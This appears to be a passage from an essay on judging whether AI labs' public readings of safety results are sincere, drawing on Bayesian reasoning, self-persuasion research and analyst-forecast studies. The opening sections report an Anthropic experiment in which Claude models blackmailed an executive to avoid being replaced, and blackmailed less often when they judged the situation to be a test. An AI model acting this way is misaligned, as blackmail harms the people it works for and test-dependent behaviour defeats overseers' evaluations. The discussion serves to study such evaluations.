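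Anthropic listed several reasons for caution. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. They had also written the emails so that blackmail looked like the only option, whereas real work usually offers more choices. In the emails, colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The emails also put the affair and the replacement close together, which may have led the models to think they were supposed to use the affair. Anthropic said it knew of no cases of this behavior in real use.

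In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It wrote that it was in a test in 64.8 percent of 500 runs and that the situation was real in 21.4 percent. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called a test. Anthropic inferred that its study might understate the danger, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

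The instruction also changed the behavior it was meant to explain, because merely raising the possibility of a test made Claude blackmail Johnson much less often. Even if Claude blackmailed him in every run where it reached no conclusion about whether it was being tested, the overall rate would be at most 30 percent, compared with 86 or 96 percent in the versions without the instruction.

### Three honest readings of one result

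Likelihood ratios, used earlier to judge a lab's statements, can also measure how much a test result reveals about a model. Suppose three labs learn that a new model blackmailed the executive. Before the test, each lab thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was dangerous, meaning that in real use it would seriously harm people to protect its goals. The labs differ only in how they think the test works.

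| What the lab thinks about the test | Chance of blackmail if the model is dangerous | Chance of blackmail if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | New probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It shows how the model would really behave | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| It invites role-play, so nearly any model would do it | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% |
| A dangerous model would often hide such behavior | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 15% |

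The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. In the first row, multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43 percent. The other rows use the same calculation. All three labs applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same result, but one more than doubled its estimate, another barely changed its estimate, and the third became less worried than before.

Each lab could find support in Anthropic's study. The lab that takes the test at face value can point out that the blackmail disappeared when the motives were removed, and that some models wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead, so they had not misunderstood what they were doing. The lab that suspects role-play can point to the tuned prompts and the conveniently placed affair. However, Claude blackmailed Johnson much less often when it wrote that it was in a test, the opposite of what we would expect if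 it did so because it recognized a staged drama. A defender of the role-play view could reply that a model that writes "this is real" may be writing in character.

Claude behaved better in the runs it called a test. This also fits the idea that a dangerous model would hide, since a model that wanted to pass would behave better when it thought it was being tested. But a dangerous model would hide only if it suspected a test. As Anthropic notes, Claude's high blackmail rate without the instruction suggests that it may not have considered whether it was being tested until someone raised the question.

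These assumptions also determine how each lab should interpret the opposite result. The lab in the bottom row thinks that a dangerous model would behave well with probability 0.5 and a safe one with probability 0.3. If the model had not blackmailed anyone, that lab should have raised its estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20 to 29 percent. If it would also have called a clean result reassuring, it is either reasoning badly or choosing its interpretations for effect. Labs could usefully be asked to publish how they would interpret each possible outcome before they see the result. This would check whether they are consistent, though not whether their assumptions are right.

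### Different priors and private evidence

Labs that agree on how strong a test's evidence is can still reach very different conclusions if they had different priors. For example, if both think a result is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, a lab that initially put the probability of danger at 1 percent would raise it to about 3 percent, while a lab that started at 50 percent would move to 75 percent. The gap between them would grow from 49 points to 72, and the first lab could truthfully say that the result hardly changed its mind.

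Priors about AI danger differ widely because there is so little history to base them on. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from millions of houses, but there is no comparable record of companies building machines more capable than people. Researchers instead rely on different theories and different analogies with other technologies.

Labs also interpret public results in light of private evidence. Each has unpublished tests, logs of how customers use its models, and knowledge of how it trained them. A lab may doubt an alarming result from a simulation because it has seen its own models behave well in millions of real tasks. Another may believe the result because it has privately seen similar behavior outside a simulation. Outsiders see how both labs respond, but not the evidence that makes their responses reasonable.

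### Why discussion may not produce agreement

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot agree to disagree. Suppose two people start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have *common knowledge* of each other's current probability that a claim is true, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Their probabilities must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never described it to each other.

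For example, two labs both start with a 20 percent estimate that a model is dangerous. Each privately runs its own test, which a dangerous model fails 75 percent of the time and a safe one fails 25 percent of the time. The model fails the first lab's test, so that lab raises its estimate to 43 percent, but it passes the second lab's test, so that lab lowers its estimate to 8 percent. When the labs tell each other their new estimates, each can work out the other's test result. The failure and the pass cancel out, and both labs return to 20 percent. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that in more complicated cases, people who keep announcing their updated probabilities to each other will agree after a finite number of rounds.

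Real labs start with different priors and do not know how their rivals' private tests work, so they cannot infer what a rival saw from what it concluded. They also rarely announce probabilities, and the public interpretations they give instead may be strategic. In the example, the second lab moves up from 8 percent only because it believes that the first lab's estimate really is 43 percent. If it suspects that the first lab is exaggerating to attract regulation, it will stay close to 8 percent. Two sincere labs can therefore keep disagreeing because each suspects the other of being insincere.

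More evidence often reduces this disagreement. If everyone knows how likely each result is from a dangerous model and from a safe one, even people with very different priors will converge. After ten independent results, each three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the lab that started at a 1 percent chance of danger would be above 99 percent.

Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved in a 2016 paper that people's beliefs can fail to converge, even with unlimited shared evidence, when they are uncertain how to interpret it. In the blackmail study, for example, a measured rate of 80 percent over 100 runs has a margin of error of about 8 points. A million runs would make the rate almost exact, and every lab would agree on it. But the labs would still have to judge how likely that rate is from a dangerous model and how likely it is from a safe one.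 If one lab thinks a dangerous model is three times as likely as a safe one to produce it, and another thinks both are about equally likely to, they will still disagree however many times they run the same test. Acemoglu and his coauthors also found that in some cases a very small uncertainty about interpretation is enough to leave a large disagreement.

Sometimes the same evidence moves people in opposite directions. This is one form of *belief polarization*, in which beliefs, as opposed to statements, move apart after the same evidence. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that it can be rational when the meaning of the evidence depends on some further fact. Suppose that two labs agree on all of these invented chances of blackmail:

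| | Model does not suspect a test | Model suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 0.9 | 0.1, because it hides |
| Safe model | 0.3 | 0.5, because it plays along |

Both labs start with a 20 percent estimate that the model is dangerous, but one puts the chance that the model suspected a test at 10 percent and the other puts it at 90 percent. For the first lab, the chance of blackmail is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the model is dangerous and 0.32 if it is safe, so seeing blackmail raises its estimate of the danger to 39 percent. For the second lab, the chances are 0.18 and 0.48, so the same result lowers its estimate to 9 percent.

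This disagreement would be easier to resolve than one over priors, because both labs could investigate whether the model suspected it was being tested. Both would move to 5 percent if they established that it did, and to 43 percent if they established that it did not. Labs that sincerely disagree should be able to identify a question like this and should want to know the answer.

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in 2019 that unbiased people should often be expected to polarize, moving further apart after seeing the same evidence. People who already worry about AI may do so partly because they think models behave much the same in tests as elsewhere, while those who don't worry may think tests produce strange behavior that means little. Each group then applies the same assumption to the next ambiguous test and becomes more confident in what it already believed, which can look like stubbornness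 or bad faith even when the reasoning is consistent.

### How arguing for a position changes beliefs

The labs in these examples reasoned honestly from their assumptions, but an incentive could have influenced those assumptions. A company that gains from alarm has reason to look for evidence that safe models would not blackmail anyone, while one that gains from reassurance has reason to look for signs that the model was role-playing. Each could then apply Bayes' rule perfectly and persuade itself of a conclusion it sincerely believes.

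The best evidence that self-persuasion happens outside the laboratory comes from student debating. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organizers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against motions on topics such as breaking up technology companies, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked how likely it was that certain factual statements that would help one side's case were true, and how likely one side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. The second question measured confidence in the arguments rather than in the debaters' own skill. Accurate answers improved debaters' chances of winning a cash prize.

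Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups' factual beliefs were the same. After fifteen minutes of preparation, those beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, as each side came to believe more strongly in the facts that suited it. Their confidence differed by 5.9 points. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Debaters whose politics matched a motion differed from the others by 4.6 points in their factual beliefs, so being randomly assigned a side mattered more than political sympathy, at least among these mostly liberal students. Before the debate, the assigned side had no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities.

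These effects remained after the debaters had heard the other side for an hour, with a gap of 5.1 points in factual beliefs and 7.9 in confidence. The debaters had listened, since they could name more of their opponents' arguments than before. Schwardmann and colleagues also found no clear evidence that raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made beliefs more accurate. Among more experienced debaters, the effect on factual beliefs was less than half as large, but the effect on confidence was just as large.

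Part of the explanation is that people search for arguments unevenly. While preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 percent of the effect on confidence. The debaters evidently did not correct for having spent most of their time on one side. An employee who spends years writing about the dangers of AI, or about the benefits of open models, could easily make the same mistake.

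### When self-persuasion is costly

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues had earlier studied self-persuasion in negotiations, where it cost both sides money. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of material from a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each student predicted how much a judge had awarded and got a bonus if the prediction was close. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each student paid simulated legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

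In the 1995 version, some students learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that it should be easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterward. The results fit this reasoning, with the gap between the two predictions 0.93 standard deviations wider when students knew their side first, according to the debating study's summary of earlier work. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that selective evaluation of information caused the bias, and that the bias caused negotiations to fail.

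The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. The results went in the same direction, but the effect on predictions was only 0.39 standard deviations. They counted the replication as a success, although their own statistical comparison now favored the hypothesis that learning one's role early had no effect on how often pairs settled. The debating study's effects were even smaller, averaging about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory work. The researchers suggested that the difference may arise because journals may prefer to publish large effects and laboratory studies may use unusually divisive topics.

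One remedy that worked well in a small experiment is to have negotiators list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked about half of 49 pairs of business students to do this before negotiating. In those pairs, plaintiffs predicted an average award $4,676 higher than defendants did, and 96 percent settled. In the other pairs, the difference was $21,783, and 65 percent settled.

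Telling people about the bias did not help. In earlier research, people who had heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Executives at rival labs might react the same way, each seeing clearly how money has influenced the other's opinion. A lab that wanted to guard against self-persuasion would do better to have its staff write out the best case against their own interpretation. Anthropic's list of caveats in the blackmail study is a step in that direction, but the experiments don't show that a routine limitations section has the same effect as an exercise done before anyone forms an opinion.

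### Telling self-persuasion from lying and from selection

A liar and a self-persuaded speaker may say the same thing in public but differ in what they privately believe, which researchers can measure by having people bet. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020), by two of the researchers behind the debating study, describes an earlier laboratory study in which people bet on how well they had done on an intellectual test. Learning that they could earn money by persuading others of their ability made them more confident, even though overconfidence could now cost them money.

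The debaters' mistakes also cost them about 2 euros each on average. They had a 65 percent chance of winning the 50-euro prize, compared with 69 percent for neutral adjudicators who answered the same questions. Someone who was only pretending to believe their side would have answered accurately and avoided the loss. Similarly, mortgage specialists who lost money on their own property during the housing bubble probably believed what they told customers. A lab's staff could make private forecasts with money at stake, and if these matched the lab's public interpretations of its results, it would be less likely that the lab was lying.

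Staff who sincerely agree with their lab might have persuaded themselves after joining, or they might have joined because they already agreed. The second possibility, called *selection*, makes most everyday evidence of self-persuasion hard to interpret. For example, practicing lawyers tend to overestimate their clients' chances of winning. But Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that lawyers also choose which side to work for.

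Spamann randomly assigned law students to argue one side of an insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court hearing, or to act as the judge. In most classes, they had at most 30 minutes to prepare. More than half of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those arguing against it, and the judges' predictions fell in between. Because the assignment was random, the difference could not have come from students choosing the side they already favored. In two of the classes, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

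AI researchers choose where to work, so the staffs of different labs could hold very different beliefs even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose half of all qualified researchers are seriously worried about AI. A lab known for caution offers everyone a job, and 60 percent of the worried researchers accept, compared with 20 percent of the others. Its staff will then be 75 percent worried. If a rival attracts researchers in the opposite proportions, its staff will be 25 percent worried. From their first day at work, the two labs' employees would sincerely interpret most safety results differently. Departures can widen the difference, because people who come to disagree with their employer are more likely to leave. In 2021, for example, a group that wanted more emphasis on safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

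Timing can help separate the two explanations. If selection explains people's views, they held those views before the job and should keep them after changing employers. If self-persuasion does, their views should shift toward the lab's interests after they join, and shift again if those interests change. The most useful evidence would be what researchers wrote before they joined a lab, and whether existing staff changed their opinions when a lab changed its business model, for instance by no longer releasing its AI models openly. The evidence from existing staff would be ambiguous if the lab made the change because its staff had already changed their minds about the danger.

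Selection also affects which disagreements the public sees. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in which both sides in a lawsuit make honest, random mistakes about what a court would award, with no bias toward either side. A case goes to trial only if the plaintiff expects a much larger award than the defendant does, and otherwise it settles. Someone who looked only at trials would therefore conclude that litigants are overconfident, even though neither side is biased. Disputes between AI labs may be similar, because reporters write about the results that labs interpret in opposite ways and seldom mention those on which they agree.

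An observer could correct for this only by comparing the labs' readings of every major result, including the undisputed ones. If labs made only honest, random errors, each would sometimes be more alarmed than suited its business and sometimes less. The pairs of students who had listed their weaknesses showed this pattern, with the defendant predicting a higher award than the plaintiff about as often as the reverse. A lab whose readings nearly always err in the direction that helps its business is probably not making random errors, but that alone can't show whether the cause is strategy, self-persuasion or selection.

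Selection and strategy can also work together. A company that wants to reassure regulators can choose a spokesperson from among the employees who were never worried, so nobody has to lie or persuade themselves of anything. It can likewise choose one who has always been worried if it wants to alarm regulators. The spokesperson would be sincere, although the company had chosen the message for its effect.

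## Why public statements are a poor measure of polarization

People who follow AI often judge how far apart the labs are by how differently they talk. This would work if labs' statements differed only because their beliefs did. To see what goes wrong when interests also matter, suppose that every lab publicly rated the danger shown by a safety result on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating, s, has three parts:

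s = m + b + e

Here m is what the lab believes, b is its bias, and e is noise, such as a careless phrase in an interview. Bias now means the number of points by which a lab's interests move its statement away from its belief, a slightly different sense from the one in Crawford and Sobel's model. The gap between two labs, A and B, is then:

s(A) − s(B) = [m(A) − m(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

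Suppose lab A says 70 and lab B says 30, with no noise. Their statements are 40 points apart. If A gains from alarm and adds 15 points, while B gains from reassurance and subtracts 15, they believe 55 and 45, which are only 10 points apart. If the biases are +20 and −20, the labs agree completely. If they are +25 and −25, lab B is more worried than lab A.

All of these explanations fit the same two statements, and no amount of further data of the same type would show which one is right. Economists call this an *identification problem*. An observer can still set limits on the real gap. If neither lab would move its rating by more than 15 points in either direction, the gap is between 10 and 70 points. To be sure that A is more worried than B, the observer would have to know that both biases are smaller than 20 points.

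Self-persuasion makes sincere disagreement harder to separate from strategic statements, because a lab that has talked itself into its position believes what it says. The effect is therefore part of m, not b. Even a perfect measure of the lab's beliefs would not show whether it reached them because of the evidence or because they were convenient.

Polarization is a change over time, and changes are easier to measure than levels if biases stay the same. Suppose the rating of lab A's public statements rises from 60 to 70 after a frightening result, while lab B's falls from 40 to 30. If each lab's bias is constant, it cancels out when we subtract the old rating from the new one, so the labs' beliefs have moved apart by 20 points. But a frightening result also changes the labs' incentives. Legislators start drafting bills and customers start asking questions, so each lab has more to gain from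 slanting its statements. If A's upward bias and B's downward bias each grew by 10 points, the ratings would move in the same way without any change in belief.

### Why counting words does not help

One popular way to compare labs is to count alarming words in their statements or have software score the tone. These methods can cover thousands of documents, which reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose noise moves a typical statement by about 20 points. Averaging 100 statements from each lab would measure the gap between the labs' statements to within about 6 points. In the example above, the observer would become very confident that the gap was 40 points when it was really 10.

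Word counts also pick up differences that have nothing to do with worry. "We found no evidence of catastrophic risk" is a reassuring sentence, but it contains the words "catastrophic" and "risk." A lab that sells security tools will write about attacks more often than one that doesn't, and a lab that publishes long technical reports will use the word "risk" more often than one that publishes short product announcements. Software may rate "our safeguards stopped the attack" as positive even if the attack frightened the people who wrote it. A careful count is useful for studying how a lab presents itself to the public, but it can't measure what the lab believes.

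### Agreement can hide disagreement

Bias can also make labs sound more alike than they are. Suppose lab A believes the danger is 70 and lab B believes it is 40, but both are about to sell shares and publicly give a reassuring 35. Their statements match, although their beliefs are 30 points apart. A shared interest in looking responsible could likewise lead labs to overstate the danger, so their agreement in September 2026 that AI development should be paced is weak evidence that they see the same danger.

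Near-unanimous votes at the US Federal Reserve have hidden a lot of disagreement. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras et al., 2025) describes a project based on several decades of transcripts from meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. When the members spoke, they did not expect the public ever to read their words. They all received the same briefings and forecasts, but they often favored two, three or more different policies at the same meeting. They rarely voted against the final decision, which usually followed the chair's preference almost exactly.

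Committee members had a reason to keep quiet, because those who dissented had less influence on later decisions, even after the researchers accounted for the content of their arguments. An outsider who counted dissenting votes would have concluded that the committee nearly always agreed. AI lab employees may also lose influence if they publicly contradict their leaders, so a company's united message is not good evidence that its staff agree.

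### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists face the same problem when they study voters. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to report a healthier economy than its opponents do. The two groups may really see the economy differently, or they may be using the survey to support their side. One way to find out is to pay people for correct answers.

In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, Prior, Sood and Khanna (*You Cannot be Serious*, 2015) asked factual questions about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some randomly chosen people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Without payment, 39.6 percent of answers were errors that favored the person's own party and 28.1 percent were errors that favored the other party, a partisan bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias fell to 6.1 points, a reduction of 47 percent. The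 margin of error was wide, so the true reduction could have been anything from almost none of the bias to nearly all of it.

In the 2008 survey, some people were not paid but read a short message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The message reduced the bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, about the same as payment, which reduced it to 3.8. Many people had apparently been treating factual questions as a chance to give an opinion. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to make people more partisan and the incentives less effective, although the second effect could have been due to chance.

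John Bullock and colleagues published similar experiments in the same year. They measured the difference between the average Republican and Democratic answers as a share of the largest possible difference. A lottery prize for correct answers reduced this gap from 12 percent to 5 percent, and direct payments reduced it from 15 percent to 6 percent. The largest payment, $1 per answer, removed 80 percent of the gap. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, reviewed nine experiments that encouraged accuracy in various ways and found that six cut the partisan gap by at least half. Across the much larger set of experiments now available, the average reduction is about a quarter overall and a third when participants were paid.

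Bullock and colleagues found that payment had larger effects when the correct answers favored Republicans than when they favored Democrats. This is evidence against the objection that people who want the money may give the answer they think the researchers consider correct, instead of the one they believe. If Republicans had assumed that professors wanted liberal answers, payment should have had the most effect on questions whose correct answers favored Democrats.

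A harder objection is that payment can make people think more carefully as well as answer more honestly. Bullock and Lenz distinguish *cheerleading*, in which people support their party by giving an answer they believe is false, from *congenial inference*, in which they search their memories selectively or guess in their party's favor. Payment reduces both, so a smaller gap does not prove that anyone was lying, and these experiments cannot separate the two. The distinction resembles the one between strategic interpretation and self-persuasion.

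Other evidence is mixed on whether people believe the partisan answers they give. In one study that Bullock and Lenz discuss, researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which had more people. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the plainly smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters. People only had to look at the photographs to answer correctly, so this was probably cheerleading. In another study, researchers let some people finish a survey five minutes early if they rejected the false claim that Obama is a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42 percent of those offered this incentive endorsed the claim, compared with 44 percent of those who weren't. They may have believed it, or five minutes may have been too small a reward to change their answers.

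Later work has shifted the emphasis from lying to ignorance. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) gave 1,253 people nine questions on politically charged facts, in several formats. In a format typical of commercial polls, people were 35 points more likely to choose the right answer when it suited their party. Adding a "don't know" option and discouraging guessing reduced the difference to 21 points. Counting only confident answers as knowledge halved the remaining difference. In earlier work with Prior and Khanna, Sood had emphasized partisans who choose answers they know to be wrong. The new results suggested that the difference was inflated mostly by people who did not know the answer and guessed in their party's favor. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) concluded that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive matters was "limited and ambiguous."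 They argued that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change, so someone who gives up one claim for a dollar may replace it with another.

An AI executive who has to comment within hours on a rival's technical paper they haven't read may also guess in this way, choosing whatever interpretation suits the company. The comment would be neither a lie nor a considered belief.

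Researchers can pay people for accurate answers only if they already know the truth or will soon learn it. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes a study in which people bet on economic figures that nobody could look up yet. The study found no evidence that they had been exaggerating their views. The same approach could work for some claims about AI, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test or how quickly criminals will adopt a technique. It would not work for the question that divides labs most, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, because nobody can check the answer in time. The payment also has to outweigh the benefit of slanting the answer. A dollar may be enough for a voter who exaggerates to support a party, but no research budget could match an executive's stake in a company worth billions.

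### Learning from repeated judgments

Researchers don't need to know the right answers if the same people make many judgments on the same scale. Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, studied 142 meetings of the Bank of England committee that sets British interest rates. The committee has five of the bank's executives and four outside experts, and it publishes every member's vote. At least one member disagreed with the majority at 64 percent of the meetings.

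In their model, the committee chooses between a higher and a lower interest rate. Each member has a probability, p, that economic conditions call for the higher one. Members also differ in which mistake they would regret more. Wrongly choosing the lower rate costs a member θ, and wrongly choosing the higher rate costs 1 − θ. The member votes for the higher rate when the expected cost of choosing the lower one is greater:

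pθ > (1 − p)(1 − θ), which simplifies to p > 1 − θ.

A member with a θ of 0.5 therefore votes for the higher rate when p is above 50 percent, while a member with a θ of 0.7, who fears inflation more, does so when p is above 30 percent. If both put p at 40 percent, they vote differently despite holding the same belief.

A long series of votes can help show whether a member has different preferences or different information, which a single vote cannot. A preference pushes a member's votes in the same direction at every meeting, whereas private information pushes them up at some meetings and down at others. Hansen and colleagues estimated that both mattered. When conditions were most uncertain, a member's private assessment raised the chance of a correct decision by up to 40 percentage points. The executives were more inclined than the outside experts to raise rates, but they also judged the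 economy more accurately.

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate different priors from different preferences. A member who neither fears nor favors inflation, but starts every meeting 70 percent sure that rates should be higher, will vote exactly like one who starts at 50 percent and has a θ of 0.7. A member whose economic theory usually implies higher rates would also look like one who dislikes inflation. As the last section explained, sincere AI labs are likely to differ in both their priors and their theories of what tests measure, so the method would classify much of their sincere divergence as bias.

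The Federal Reserve transcripts contain more information than votes because members also explained their choices. Howes and colleagues found that members disagreed mainly about how strongly interest rates affect prices compared with jobs and output, and much less about what the committee should try to achieve. After accounting for those beliefs, they found a much less sharp division between "hawks" and "doves," who supposedly care more about inflation and jobs, respectively. People who had inferred members' values from their votes had often mistaken a difference in beliefs for a difference in goals.

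There is no comparable record for AI labs. Nobody asks every lab to rate every major safety result on the same scale, and labs can stay silent about results they would rather not discuss. A government institute or a university could collect such ratings, ideally as probabilities with reasons. Building a record comparable to the one from 142 meetings would take years, and the labs might slant their ratings once they knew people were studying them.

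### Exaggeration, overconfidence and wishful thinking

Financial analysts make repeated forecasts that anyone can soon check, so researchers can study their mistakes in more detail. An analyst who predicts a company's earnings can see the consensus forecast, c, and has private information that points to a different figure, y. The best forecast is a weighted average of the two, hy + (1 − h)c, where h depends on how reliable the private information is. The analyst may give the private information a different weight, k.

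Outsiders can't see y, h or k, but they can detect exaggeration from the pattern of errors. Suppose the consensus is 100 cents a share, an analyst's private information points to 120, and the two are equally reliable. The right weight on the private information, h, is then 0.5, and the best forecast is 110. An analyst who uses a weight k of 0.75 will publish 115. Actual earnings will average 110, so this forecast, 15 cents above the consensus, will typically be 5 cents too high. The predictable error is a third of the forecast's distance from the consensus, and in general that fraction is 1 − h/k. If the analyst had used the right weight, the distance would not predict the error.

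Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, applied this test to 1.37 million forecasts from 1985 to 2001. Forecasts above the consensus were too high by about 75 percent of their distance from it, and forecasts below it also tended to be too high, by about 14 percent of their distance. Analysts thus put too much weight on their private information when it was good news and too little when it was bad.

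The analysts might have exaggerated because they were overconfident or because it benefited them. Chen and Jiang reasoned that overconfident analysts would not know how good they were, so a run of past successes would make them exaggerate more, while their true ability would make no difference. Strategic analysts would know their ability, and the weaker ones would exaggerate more because they had less future reputation to lose. Exaggeration changes how far a forecast moves the consensus but not in which direction, so Chen and Jiang measured ability by how often each analyst's forecasts moved the consensus toward the earnings the company later reported.

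The results mostly supported the strategic explanation. Among analysts with similar records, the less able ones exaggerated more. Analysts also exaggerated more when they covered heavily traded stocks, which could bring their employers more commissions, and they slanted forecasts further toward optimism when their employers would do investment banking business with the company. They slanted less when the earnings announcement was near and people would remember their mistakes. Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives mattered more than overconfidence, though they did not rule out overconfidence.

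However, this reasoning holds only if mistaken beliefs do not respond to incentives. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, propose that they do. They compared forecasts of earnings and capital spending that the same analysts made on the same day for the same companies. Analysts reacted too little to news when they forecast earnings and too much when they forecast capital spending, a pattern that neither overconfidence alone nor a wish to stay near the consensus would explain. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people enjoy believing their information is good, and believe it more strongly when mistakes have smaller consequences for them. Earnings forecasts can be checked sooner than capital spending forecasts and matter more for an analyst's career. Overreaction was also stronger in longer-range forecasts.

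If they are right, a speaker who makes bolder claims when errors have few consequences may still be sincere. The evidence is mixed, since a prize ten times larger did not clearly make the debaters in the previous section more accurate. But if the view holds, AI labs' claims about distant catastrophes or the safety of future models should be the most prone to both deliberate exaggeration and wishful thinking, because they take the longest to check.

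Chen and Jiang also warn against assuming that the most extreme forecaster is the most biased. A lab that exaggerates its evidence can sound more moderate than one that doesn't. Suppose that two labs each have private evidence suggesting a figure for some danger 40 points above the consensus. The first lab's evidence is excellent, so it correctly gives it a weight of 0.5 and announces a figure 20 points above the consensus. The second lab's evidence is poor and deserves a weight of 0.1, but the lab gives it 0.3 and announces a figure 12 points above the consensus.

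### A before-and-after comparison

There are few cases where an AI lab's judgments can be compared with a known truth or with repeated judgments of the same kind, but labs' incentives do change, sometimes on a known date. If a lab reinterprets an old result when its interests change, and no new evidence has appeared, evidence can't explain the new interpretation. A share offering or a new law could make this kind of test possible.

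Researchers would first choose a set of published safety results and collect everything the labs had said about them. After an event that changed a lab's incentives, they would collect new statements about the same results. People who did not know the date or the speaker would score each statement from 0 to 100. The researchers would also need a comparison lab whose incentives had not changed, to account for anything that affected the whole industry.

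Suppose that lab A's average rating falls from 60 to 45 after it announces a share sale, while the comparison lab's falls from 40 to 37. The estimated effect of the sale is the difference between the two changes:

(45 − 60) − (37 − 40) = −12

Lab A would have become 12 points more reassuring than it otherwise would have been. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. Prior and colleagues also subtracted one gap from another, but they assigned payments at random, so they could be more confident that nothing else explained the result.

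Comparing a lab's statements before and after a bill becomes law can also help show whether they are strategic, because they can influence the bill's passage only while it is pending. If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to help pass California's SB 53, its interpretations of the same results should have become calmer once the bill was law. The law's heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so labs below that limit have less at stake and could serve as a rough comparison. Even if Anthropic's interpretations did not become calmer, its warnings could still be strategic, because it could be trying to influence later bills.

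Other things could produce the same numbers. Labs choose when to sell shares, and they might do so just after private tests have reassured them. US securities rules restrict what companies may say during an offering, and lawyers tone down statements to avoid lawsuits, so the wording could change even if nobody meant to influence investors. A lab might also appoint a new spokesperson, or it might change its tone months before the announcement, which would make the "before" statements a misleading baseline. New research could change how people interpret the old results, and two labs with different prior beliefs would respond to it differently even if neither was biased.

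A good comparison lab would be hard to find. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public, so comparing them would not show how either would have behaved without a sale. Google and Meta went public long before, but a rival's offering affects their interests too, and a major law usually covers all the largest labs. With so few companies, one executive's change of mind could look like the effect of an offering.

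Even a clean result would show only how much the event changed what the lab said, not how biased the lab had been beforehand or whether its leaders were now pretending. The debaters came to believe their assigned side after 15 minutes of preparation, so executives who spend months before a share sale telling investors that the company is a good investment may come to believe it too. If their tone returned to normal soon after the sale, strategy would be the more likely explanation, because a belief people have argued themselves into should fade more slowly. Researchers could make the test more convincing by choosing the results to study, the comparison lab and the scoring rules before the event, so that they could not pick whichever combination supported their view of the company.

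## Comparing what a lab tells different audiences

An observer can compare what a lab tells two audiences at about the same time, if the lab has more reason to slant one message than the other. The observer can sometimes learn something sooner this way than from a before-and-after comparison, which requires the lab's incentives to change first. Economists developed a test of this kind for stock analysts.

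### The two-tongues test

Analysts at investment banks rate a company's shares on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy" and forecast its earnings per share for the year. Their ratings have long been too favorable on average. Some analysts may be sincerely overoptimistic, for instance because they choose to cover companies they like. Others may be trying to get small investors to buy, or flattering the company's managers in the hope that their bank will handle future share offerings.

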